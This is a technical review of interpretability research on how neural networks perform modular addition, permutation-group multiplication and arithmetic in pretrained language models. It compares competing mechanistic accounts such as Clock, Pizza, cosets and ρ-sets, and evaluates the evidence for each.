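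A wave can pick out a coset if and only if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it gives the same value to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. When the modulus is prime, no wave repeats before it has covered all the numbers, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that sit close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers eight apart are next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds most strongly to a = 0 also responds strongly to 8, 16, 105 and 97.

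On this account, each neuron has a preferred value for a and another for b. It is most active when both inputs are near their preferred values, and its output weights raise the scores of answers near the sum of those preferred values. Together, the neurons in a cluster raise the scores of an approximate coset around a + b. Clusters at other frequencies raise the scores of different sets, and the right answer is near the centre of all of them. The network adds scores instead of strictly intersecting the sets, so an answer just outside one set is not ruled out.

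#### The evidence

McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, both MLPs without attention and transformers with ordinary or constant attention. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced the input to each ReLU in the first layer with the best-fitting sum of one wave in a and one in b. In later layers, they replaced the inputs with sums of waves at the same frequencies. For most combinations, accuracy stayed at 100% in all ten networks. In the deeper transformers, the sums for neurons after the first layer also had to include waves in a + b.

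They also examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues released. After they renumbered the inputs so that every neuron had frequency 1, neurons from the Pizza and Clock networks looked nearly identical.

These results are good evidence about the form of first-layer neurons, but weaker evidence for the Chinese remainder interpretation. The proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets works for any neuron whose input is a wave, because the definition of an approximate coset allows a set of almost any width. Clock and Pizza both fit this description, so it does not identify which one a network uses. McCracken and colleagues intend it to cover both, and compare the situation to one search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

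A more demanding prediction is that networks should learn frequencies that give exact cosets, where these exist, more often than other frequencies. All the architectures did so modulo 66, but MLPs trained from 100,000 random starting points modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, did not. McCracken and colleagues count both results in favour of their account, the first because it resembles the exact theorem and the second because it shows that prime and composite moduli work alike. The prediction is therefore not much of a test unless they specify in advance when networks should learn these frequencies more often.

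### Disc, circle or torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza more directly by studying the shape that a whole neuron cluster produces. They recorded each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters its ReLU. For every input pair, the pre-activations of a cluster give one point in a space with as many dimensions as neurons. The algorithms predict different shapes for the full set of points:

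- If attention has already computed the summed angle, as in a strict Clock, all pairs with the same sum land on the same point, and the points form a circle.
- If each neuron receives a wave from a and a wave from b with equal phases, the points form the disc of midpoints that Pizza uses.
- If the two phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions.

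In the Clock and Pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance of the cluster examined. In both networks the points filled a disc rather than lying on a circle, which would also need only two dimensions. A network that concatenates its embeddings needed four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variance, as expected for a torus.

The pattern held in larger samples. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology to count the loops in each shape across 100 networks of each type. First-layer clusters were mostly discs in transformers with either kind of attention, and tori in networks that concatenate. They also found the input pair that most strongly activated each neuron in 703 networks of each type. On the same measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed from each other by only 0.02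 to 0.03, and from the concatenating networks by 0.17 to 0.21.

They conclude that the strict Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their theorem about discs and tori cannot establish this, because it assumes that each neuron receives one wave from a and one from b. Their evidence is the measured shapes, which cover addition modulo 59 under a limited range of training settings.

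Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own results also contain evidence of a difference. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons received a wave in a + b as well as the separate waves in a and b. The researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that performs part of the multiplication.

### Where the multiplication happens

Transformers with ordinary attention and those with constant attention arguably learn the same algorithm, because ReLUs do most of the multiplying in both, with similar neurons and similar phases. They could also be said to learn two different algorithms, because ordinary attention, unlike constant attention, makes the gradients asymmetric and can multiply waves, as two of the four heads do in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

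The disagreement is partly about definitions. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together, while in the stricter version that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues test, attention completes the multiplication before the MLP.

The fraction of variance explained can test the strict version, in which attention has already computed the summed angle. A neuron's activation would then be ReLU(cos(w(a+b) + φ)), so its ρ(ab) terms should explain 84% of its variance, and its ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms should explain none.

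| Case | ρ(ab) share of pre-activation | ρ(ab) share of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Clock, calculated | 100% | 84% |
| One wave from each input, calculated | 0% | 10.9% |
| Chughtai and colleagues' C113 transformers, average | not reported | 16.8% |
| Their C113 networks without attention, average | not reported | 12.0% |

The transformers are much closer to the second row than to the first, so a strict Clock cannot describe most of their neurons' activity. Their share is higher than in the networks without attention, as it would be if attention did part of the multiplication. On this evidence, the two kinds of transformer differ in how much of the multiplication attention does, and this amount can vary between frequencies in the same network.

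The averages cannot show whether the network needs attention's contribution. To decide this, a researcher would measure the ρ(ab) share of each neuron's pre-activation, then subtract only the waves in a + b from the pre-activations, one frequency at a time, and run the rest of the network unchanged. If the loss barely changes, attention's products are incidental and both kinds of transformer rely on the same ReLU mechanism. If the loss rises sharply at some frequencies, the network needs attention's products there and combines two mechanisms.

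McCracken and colleagues' replacement experiment is close to this test. It supports a single mechanism, since networks usually stayed accurate when their first-layer neurons kept only their single-input waves. However, fitting clean waves can strengthen a weak signal, and accuracy can stay perfect despite a large rise in loss. Subtracting only the a + b waves and reporting the loss would avoid both problems.

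## Three explanations of the same permutation networks

Researchers have found it harder to agree on an algorithm for permutations than for modular addition. In 2023 and 2024, three groups trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons on S5, saw similar patterns in the weights and explained them differently. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply the matrices of a representation. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues argued that the networks work with subgroups. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then combined parts of both accounts into a third.

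### A neuron that detects a coset

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations in S5 leave the object in place 1 where it is, and combining any two of these gives another. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. This subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations each, one for each place where the object in place 1 can end up.

Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that uses such cosets. Suppose that a moves the object in place 1 to place k, that b moves the object in place j to place 5, and that ab means a followed by b. The neuron receives 6 − 2k from the first input and 2j − 6 from the second, so its activation is ReLU(2(j − k)). The product ab is in the coset of permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k, so the neuron outputs zero whenever ab is in that coset.

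A zero output from the neuron does not show that ab is in the coset, because the ReLU also outputs zero when j is smaller than k. Of the 25 equally likely combinations of j and k, ten activate the neuron and 15 do not, and ab is in the coset for only five of those 15. A second neuron with both signs reversed activates for the other ten. Together the two neurons output 2|j − k|, which is zero only when ab is in the coset.

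There are 25 such cosets, one for each starting place and each destination. When the neurons for a coset fire, their output weights lower the scores of the answers in it relative to the others. This never lowers the right answer's relative score, because the neurons for the cosets containing it do not fire. A wrong answer moves at least two objects to different places than ab does, so the neurons for at least two of its cosets fire and lower its score.

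Ideally, each coset would act as a perfect switch that subtracts 1 from the score of every answer in it. The score of c would then be minus the number of objects that c and ab move to different places. The character of the standard representation is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The ideal score is therefore the character of abc⁻¹ minus 4, so a network that only counted cosets could produce the logits that matrix multiplication predicts.

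### Measuring concentration on cosets

To find which subgroup a neuron follows, Stander and colleagues measured how much its input weights vary within each coset. For a function f on the group, which can be u(a) or v(b), and a subgroup H, they compute

C_H(f) = Σ Var[f within a coset of H] / Var[f],

where the sum runs over all the cosets. It is zero when f is constant on every coset. Because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, a function unrelated to the cosets scores roughly the number of cosets. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so a computer can try them all for every neuron. (The one-element subgroup has to be left out, since every function is constant on its cosets.)

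They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, some subgroup gave a value below 1, and for most of these the value was below 10⁻⁶.

The measure also works on checkpoints, without a list of candidate representations. One neuron in an S5 network came to follow a subgroup of 20 permutations, which has six cosets. At step 100,000 its left input weights had a score of 2.96, so about half of their variance (2.96/6) was still within the cosets, though they were already strongly negative on one coset. By step 130,000 the score had fallen below 10⁻⁵, and the weights changed little afterwards. Across a whole network, the median score dropped quickly from about 1 to almost zero as the validation loss approached a small value.

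Stander and colleagues then removed every neuron with a score of 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. The median network also kept 100% accuracy with a stricter cutoff of 10⁻⁵, which removed 24 of its 128 neurons. The coset neurons are therefore enough to produce the answers, but this test does not show how they do so.

### Objections to matrix multiplication

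Stander and colleagues found no sign of representation matrices in the embeddings or of matrix products in the neurons, apart from the sign representation. They attributed the match between logits and characters to coset counting, and raised several further objections:

- **Constant values on cosets.** Matrix multiplication does not predict that a neuron's input weights will be constant on cosets. An arbitrary combination of the 16 entries of the standard representation takes many more than five values.
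- **Similar output weights.** Neurons that follow the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons with merely related subgroups, which often share a representation, the average was −0.002.
- **More subgroups than representations.** S5 has only seven irreducible representations. Neurons that follow the ten symmetries of a pentagon carry one five-dimensional representation in some runs and the other in the rest, although the coset circuit behaves the same way.
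- **Absolute values.** Replacing the ReLU with |x| lowers the loss, which they call "a very strange property" that matrix multiplication does not predict.

The first objection, which points to a regularity in the weights that Chughtai and colleagues had missed, has held up best. But the coset account is also incomplete, because Stander and colleagues could not explain why the trained neurons use only one representation when a function that is constant on cosets usually contains several.

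### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both patterns. The standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, the five coordinate vectors with their components along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) removed. They use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes. The ρ-sets they extracted from trained networks formed a tetrahedron for S4 and an icosahedron for A5.

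In their account, each neuron has two vectors, y and z, from a finite ρ-set B. All the neurons in the circuit share a third vector, x, which need not belong to the set. Up to scale, the neuron's two input weights and its output weight are

u(a) = yᵀρ(a)x, v(b) = −xᵀρ(b)z and w(c) = −yᵀρ(c)z.

The circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair (y, z), or several whose contributions add up to the same total. Its logit for the answer c is

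f(c) = −Σ yᵀρ(c)z × ReLU[yᵀρ(a)x − xᵀρ(b)z],

summed over all y and z in B.

The next step depends on the set being complete. Multiplying every y by ρ(a⁻¹) only reorders the set, and so does multiplying every z by ρ(b). Renaming the vectors accordingly gives

f(c) = −Σ yᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)z × ReLU[xᵀ(y − z)].

Now a, b and c appear only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. For the right answer, the factor yᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)z is therefore yᵀz, which is largest when y = z. The terms with y = z vanish because ReLU(0) = 0, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. For some representations, including the standard one, Wu and colleagues prove that no other answer can score higher, whatever x is.

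#### One neuron under all three accounts

The coset neuron described earlier is a special case. Let x = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and let y and z be the vectors for places 1 and 5. Then yᵀρ(a)x is the entry of x for the place to which a moves the first object, which is 6 − 2k. Similarly, −xᵀρ(b)z is 2j − 6. This neuron is constant on cosets because it depends on where a permutation sends a vector that 24 permutations fix and most move. It is also a weighted sum of entries of the standard representation.

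The example also gives a prediction for the fractions of variance in S5, which the cosine neuron could not provide. Averaging over the 25 combinations of j and k gives the first row below:

| Standard neurons in S5 | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example neuron, calculated | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Chughtai and colleagues' network, measured | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

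The agreement suggests that the small ρ(ab) share and the residual are normal for such a neuron. The exact shares depend on x, so they do not confirm the account by themselves.

The same structure explains the correlations between output weights. For two neurons in the standard circuit, the correlation is 1 if they share both y and z, −1/4 if they share only one of them, and 1/16 if they share neither. These values average to zero over the whole circuit, so an average near zero among neurons with the same representation is not evidence against representations.

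#### Why the logits are not plain characters

Matrix multiplication and ρ-sets predict different logits. If the network multiplies matrices, the score is the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which weights all directions equally. In a ρ-set circuit, x gives some directions more weight than others. With the x above, a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a single swap scores 2, 4, 6 or 8 points lower, depending on which two objects are swapped. Under matrix multiplication, all ten swaps would lower the score by the same amount.

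As a result, the standard character explains only 53% of the variance of this circuit's logits, although the circuit always gives the right answer. No choice of x can raise this figure above 57% for a set of five vectors. A network whose logits have low similarity to the characters may therefore still multiply correctly.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the standard character explains at least 79% of the logits' variance that remains after the sign character's share is removed. This exceeds the limit for a single exact circuit with five vectors, so the network must do something more, such as use several different vectors x.

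### Sparse and constant on cosets

Wu and colleagues also show precisely how the two earlier observations are related. They call a function xᵀρ(g)y a projected ρ-set if y belongs to a ρ-set and some permutation other than the identity fixes y. They prove that a function is a projected ρ-set exactly when it is both sparse (a weighted sum of the entries of one irreducible representation) and constant on the cosets of some nontrivial subgroup.

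One direction is easy to prove. The expression xᵀρ(g)y is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). If a permutation h fixes y, then ρ(gh)y = ρ(g)y, so the expression has the same value throughout each left coset of the subgroup of permutations that fix y.

For the other direction, if f is constant on the cosets of a subgroup, we can give each coset its own coordinate. The group permutes these coordinates, and this defines a representation that splits into irreducible pieces. The function f splits into one term for each piece, and if f is sparse, only the term for ρ remains. Projecting the coordinate vectors onto the piece for ρ produces a set of vectors that ρ permutes, and f is a projection of that set.

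The last step assumes that ρ occurs only once among the pieces, and the result can fail if it occurs twice. For example, let f be the sum of two unrelated numbers, one that depends on where g moves the first object and one that depends on where g moves the second, each averaging zero over the five places. This function is sparse and constant on cosets, but it generally needs two vectors y instead of one. This exception matters little for the trained networks, because Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' coefficient matrices were close to rank one, which rules out such sums.

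Neither property is enough by itself. The character of the standard representation is sparse but not constant on cosets, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. The function that is 1 on the pentagon's symmetries and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but mixes several representations.

### Set size and how often networks learn a representation

Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why their networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign, since both have four dimensions. Wu and colleagues explain it by the number of neurons required. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so its minimum size is the square of the size of the smallest ρ-set:

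| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| first five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

In the product with the sign, an odd permutation also reverses the vector it moves, so the set must include the opposite of each of the five vectors. This doubles the set's size and quadruples the number of neurons. The sign itself is an exception to the general formula. Its matrices are one-dimensional, so two neurons and an output bias are enough.

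Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional representation, but 12 is the number of permutations that leave each vector fixed. The set has 120/12 = 10 vectors. With that correction, set size still broadly follows the order in which Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks favoured the representations, although it doesn't distinguish between the two representations that need 100 neurons. It also fits the absence of the six-dimensional representation, whose circuit would need 400 neurons when the layer has only 128.

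Newer work suggests that a different factor, how much of each representation the initial weights contain, matters in wide networks. In networks of squaring neurons that He and colleagues trained on S4, higher-dimensional representations took up a larger share of the neurons. The random initial weights contain more of a high-dimensional representation because it has more matrix entries, and competition within each neuron amplifies this lead. In their analysis, low-dimensional representations could ultimately reach a higher value of the quantity that training increases, but the initial lead mattered more.

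The two findings are compatible if small sets have an advantage only when neurons are scarce. Under He and colleagues' argument, two representations of equal dimension also have the same head start, so the argument does not replace set size as an explanation of the original puzzle.

### Interventions that do not separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues tested their circuit by altering parts of the trained S5 networks. They correctly predicted that the left and right embeddings would not be interchangeable, because one stores right cosets and the other left cosets. They also correctly predicted that reversing the sign of both embeddings would not hurt performance, since two numbers that cancel still cancel when both signs are reversed, but that reversing only one would ruin it.

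Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group. Its networks therefore cannot use the coset circuit, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction:

| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | C53 accuracy | C53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
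| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Each figure is an average over 128 runs. The unmodified networks have a higher loss on C53 because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps.

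In a ρ-set circuit, the contributions from the ReLU's linear half cancel exactly, so only |x|/2 affects the logits. Replacing the ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal. Doubling the logits approximately squares a small loss, and the square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the large drop in loss on S5 is expected. A network that multiplied matrices with ReLUs would behave in the same way.

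Reversing one sign also has a general effect, because it reverses the sign of the product of the two inputs. In modular addition, it shifts one wave by half a turn, which turns the peak at the right answer into a trough. This explains why the loss rises far above the 3.97 expected from guessing among 53 possible answers. The interventions could have refuted the coset account if they had failed, but their success gives little reason to prefer it to its rivals.

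A broader coset account that allows approximate cosets, like those McCracken and colleagues describe, could explain the networks for C53, but it would not support the claim that the interventions identify exact subgroups.

### Explanations as compact proofs

As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, the approach that Yip and colleagues applied to modular addition. Here the explanation has to guarantee a whole network's accuracy. If it captures how the network works, a program should be able to use it to prove a good lower bound on the accuracy with less computation than running the network on every pair. Their program follows four steps:

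1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. For each pair, calculate the largest error that the differences between the real and idealised weights could cause in that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is greater than this error. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

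The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation leads to large differences in step 3, so the program can guarantee few pairs or none.

Step 2 takes very little compute for a ρ-set circuit. The circuit's logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run of the idealised network is enough. For m neurons and a group of n elements, the total work grows as mn² instead of the mn³ needed to check every pair. With 128 neurons and S5, mn³ is about 221 million and mn² is about 1.8 million, though the measured reduction in time was much smaller.

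#### Results on 100 networks

On 100 networks trained on S5, checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4% on accuracy. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. The coset program's bound was 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues also inspected the weights and found that 55 of the networks fitted the ρ-set account. The average bound for these was 91.7%, which contributes 50.4 percentage points to the average across all 100 networks. The other 45 added almost nothing. In some of them, x differed from neuron to neuron, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, neurons for some of the pairs (y, z) were missing. Either defect breaks the step that reorders the set.

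The 91.7% figure describes networks that had already passed an inspection for the predicted structure, so 50.4% better summarizes how well the account covers S5. The account covers other groups less well: 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5 failed the same inspection. The features of single neurons, such as rank-one coefficients, appeared in every group that Wu and colleagues examined, but the neurons did not always combine as predicted.

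The 0.75 seconds do not include the time needed to label each neuron with its representation and vectors. Wu and colleagues ran this labelling several times for each network and kept the version with the best bound. Repeating the labelling does not make the guarantee less reliable, but finding and checking the explanation could together take longer than testing all 14,400 pairs.

#### What a bound of zero means

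A bound of zero is weak evidence against the coset account. That account does not specify which values a neuron should have on its cosets, how its output weights should vary or what the output bias does, so the program had to assume the worst case for these. The idealised coset networks did have positive margins, but the possible errors were larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices.

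A high bound is much better evidence, because a program given only a simplified description of the weights is unlikely to prove near-perfect accuracy unless that description captures most of what matters. But the bound covers only accuracy. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss instead, neither of their two methods gave a useful result, so the explanation accounts for which answer the network gives but not for how much probability it assigns to that answer.

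### Matrix multiplication revisited

Work from 2025 and 2026 again makes representations central to the explanation, but changes the original account. The proof by He and colleagues for squaring neurons leads to the same rank-one, aligned coefficients that Wu and colleagues had measured in individual ReLU neurons. In that simplified setting, the proof also explains why each neuron keeps a single representation, which Stander and colleagues had not explained.

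However, the proof treats each neuron separately. It allows the vectors to point in many directions, whereas a ρ-set circuit needs neurons whose vectors belong to one finite set. He and colleagues also prove that the whole network gives the right answers for groups in which order does not matter, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

Shutman and colleagues give an explanation based more literally on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the usual method takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Shutman and colleagues argue that networks trained on group multiplication also discover schemes that use fewer multiplications. Their main evidence comes from a modified network that multiplies pairs of neurons instead of applying a ReLU, so that each pair performs one multiplication. For matrices small enough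 to check, the trained networks often needed no more multiplications than the best known schemes.

A ρ-set circuit may need even less computation because it never has to produce the full matrix product. For the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation, the usual method takes 64 multiplications and Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49. The smallest ρ-set circuit has 25 neurons. These counts are not strictly comparable, because a ReLU is not a multiplication and the tasks differ. The circuit only needs scores that are highest at c = ab, and a weighted trace is enough for that. Its 25 neurons still contain enough information to recover every entry of ρ(ab), which explains how Chughtai and colleagues could reconstruct the matrices from the activations even if the network never used them as matrices.

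## Applying the method to arithmetic in language models

In small networks, researchers can run every input pair, test every irreducible representation and assume that each neuron does only one thing. None of this works for a pretrained language model. The same sum can be phrased in any number of ways, and a neuron that helps with addition may also help with dates or computer code. Researchers also have no complete list of candidates to test, because ordinary addition never wraps around. On the integers, every period, whole or fractional, gives a different representation, and a network could also use rules that no single period describes.

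If the wording is fixed, the prompt "a + b =" with whole numbers a and b from 0 to 300 has only 90,601 versions, so a researcher can still record a neuron's response to all of them. The main studies do this with open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than today's best.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 70 billion parameters. They used prompts of four tokens (pieces of text that the model processes as single units), such as "226 − 68 =". Every number, including the answer, had to fit in one token. To find the relevant components, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

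A neuron in such a model may vary with the numbers without affecting the answer, so they selected neurons by their effect on the output. Their technique, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures how the probabilities change. If r is the right answer and r′ is the answer to the other prompt, the effect is

½ {[P\*(r′) − P(r′)] / P(r′) + [P(r) − P\*(r)] / P\*(r)},

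where P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of these 16 layers, which is about 1.5% of each layer and 3,200 neurons in total. The sets for two operators share on average 54% of their combined neurons.

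These neurons were enough to preserve most of the model's performance when every other neuron in the same layers was fixed at its mean activation. However, the performance measure compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it barely penalises a wrong answer whose logit is only slightly higher.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues inspected how the selected neurons respond to different operands and drew up a list of rules, which they call heuristics. A neuron may respond when:

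- a number lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5
- a number's digits fit a pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place
- the two operands are equal
- the answer to a division is one of two to four particular values.

The first three kinds of rule can apply to either operand or to the answer.

To test whether a neuron matched a rule, the researchers counted the k prompts that satisfy the rule, took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active, and measured the overlap between the two sets. They treated an overlap of at least 60% as a match. For rules about the answer, they first multiplied each activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights favour the right answer. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule.

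That figure counts neurons and does not measure how much of their activity the rules explain. The test uses only the order of the activations, and some rules are easy to match. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron with random activations would score about 50% on the rule "a is even", only ten percentage points below the cutoff.

Related rules can also be confused. Suppose a neuron responds only to how small a + b is. The one-third of prompts with the smallest sums overlaps by 65% with the prompts in which a is at most 100, so the neuron would pass as a detector of small first operands and, by the same calculation, of small second operands.

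The labels also change with the format of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found neurons that mattered in all three formats. But in Llama-3-8B, only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition matched exactly the same kinds of rule in every format, and the average over the four operators was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher. The labels in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75.

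Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But a linear classifier can already decode the answer from many of the layers involved, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the computation.

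### Removing the neurons behind a rule

Nikankin and colleagues tested their labels with two ablations. In the first, they set all neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and for most rules it fell less on other prompts. In the second, they removed neurons for several rules that applied to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

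The labels therefore predict which prompts a neuron helps with. The ablations are weaker evidence that the rules are the mechanism. For rules about the answer, the matching procedure already favours neurons that raise the right answer's logit on the relevant prompts, so removing those neurons should reduce accuracy however they compute their activations. A stricter test would replace each activation with an idealised version of its rule, as Nanda and colleagues did with waves in their small transformer.

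The model's mistakes also show that having neurons with a matching rule is not enough to produce the right answer. In a comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's logit.

### Periodic features in addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for periodic patterns instead of rules. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on unseen problems. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP module into logits for the numbers 0 to 520 and applied a Fourier transform to these logits.

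Slow waves favoured numbers close to the answer, while waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 distinguished between neighbouring numbers. For 15 + 93, for example, one MLP favoured every even number. The researchers tested both kinds of wave by removing those with periods above or below roughly 10:

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
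| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly supply the answer's approximate size, and attention supplies most of the fast waves. The last column also shows that the MLPs' fast waves provide some backup, since they seem almost unnecessary until attention's are removed too. The filters act on whole modules, so they do not show which neurons produce the waves, and an attention module may be passing on waves that an earlier MLP computed.

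#### What pretrained embeddings contribute

GPT-2-XL's pretrained embeddings for numbers already contain the fast waves. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy and developed no such waves. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% when it had fixed pretrained embeddings and only its other weights started out random. This shows that pretrained embeddings help, but not that the waves are the reason, because the embeddings also group numbers by size.

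A peak in an embedding's Fourier spectrum is weak evidence by itself. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a peak at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to identify a number's remainder modulo T. The peak measures how far apart the average embeddings for the different remainders are. If the embeddings for each remainder are widely scattered around their average, they can still overlap with those for other remainders.

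The researchers trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same web text. A classifier using the transformer's embeddings identified the last digit of about 87% of numbers. In an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the wave at period 10 was stronger, but the classifier did no better than chance. The peaks remained even when the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall, but the classifier again did no better than chance.

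Random vectors are therefore too weak a baseline for a language model's embeddings, because the counts of numbers in text have the same peaks. Fu and colleagues argue that Nanda and colleagues' inference from Fourier spectra was unreliable for the same reason. That objection applies to the embeddings, but Nanda and colleagues also measured how their network's output used the waves and tested the waves by ablating them.

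### A helix and a Clock-like computation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined slow and fast components in one formula. They describe a number *a* with nine functions, which are its value and its two coordinates on each of four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. These functions trace a generalised helix, because the number moves around the circles as its value increases.

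To test the formula in GPT-J, the researchers ran the model on a sum, replaced its internal vector for the first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the logit for the new sum rose. The helix's version raised it by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 rise from using the model's own vector for that number. A version built from the first nine principal components, which capture the most variance possible in nine dimensions, raised it by 6.13.

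"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. The evidence from neurons comes from 4,587 of them, or 1% of the total. The model still solved 80% of the problems when all the other neurons were held at their mean activations.

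The fit for each neuron's pre-activation uses a linear term and four waves in each of a, b and a + b, for a total of 27 parameters to cover 10,000 input pairs. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the model performed about 75% as well.

These fits describe a neuron's input, but multiplication would happen in the nonlinearity that follows. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines a and b. Their main evidence that the MLPs perform this step is that neurons in layers 14 to 18 receive mostly waves in a and b, while later neurons receive mostly waves in a + b.

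### From waves to individual neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined neurons' activations and output weights in Llama-3.1-8B, as well as their inputs. They prompted the model with questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than using waves with a period of 12, the obvious candidates for months. When the researchers copied the part of the model's internal vector that carries the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never output a month.

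To find the neurons that compute the sum, the researchers trained a procedure to locate a 16-dimensional subspace that carries the sum. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output weights had more than 16% of their squared length in that subspace. The share expected by chance is about 0.4%. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, met the 16% threshold.

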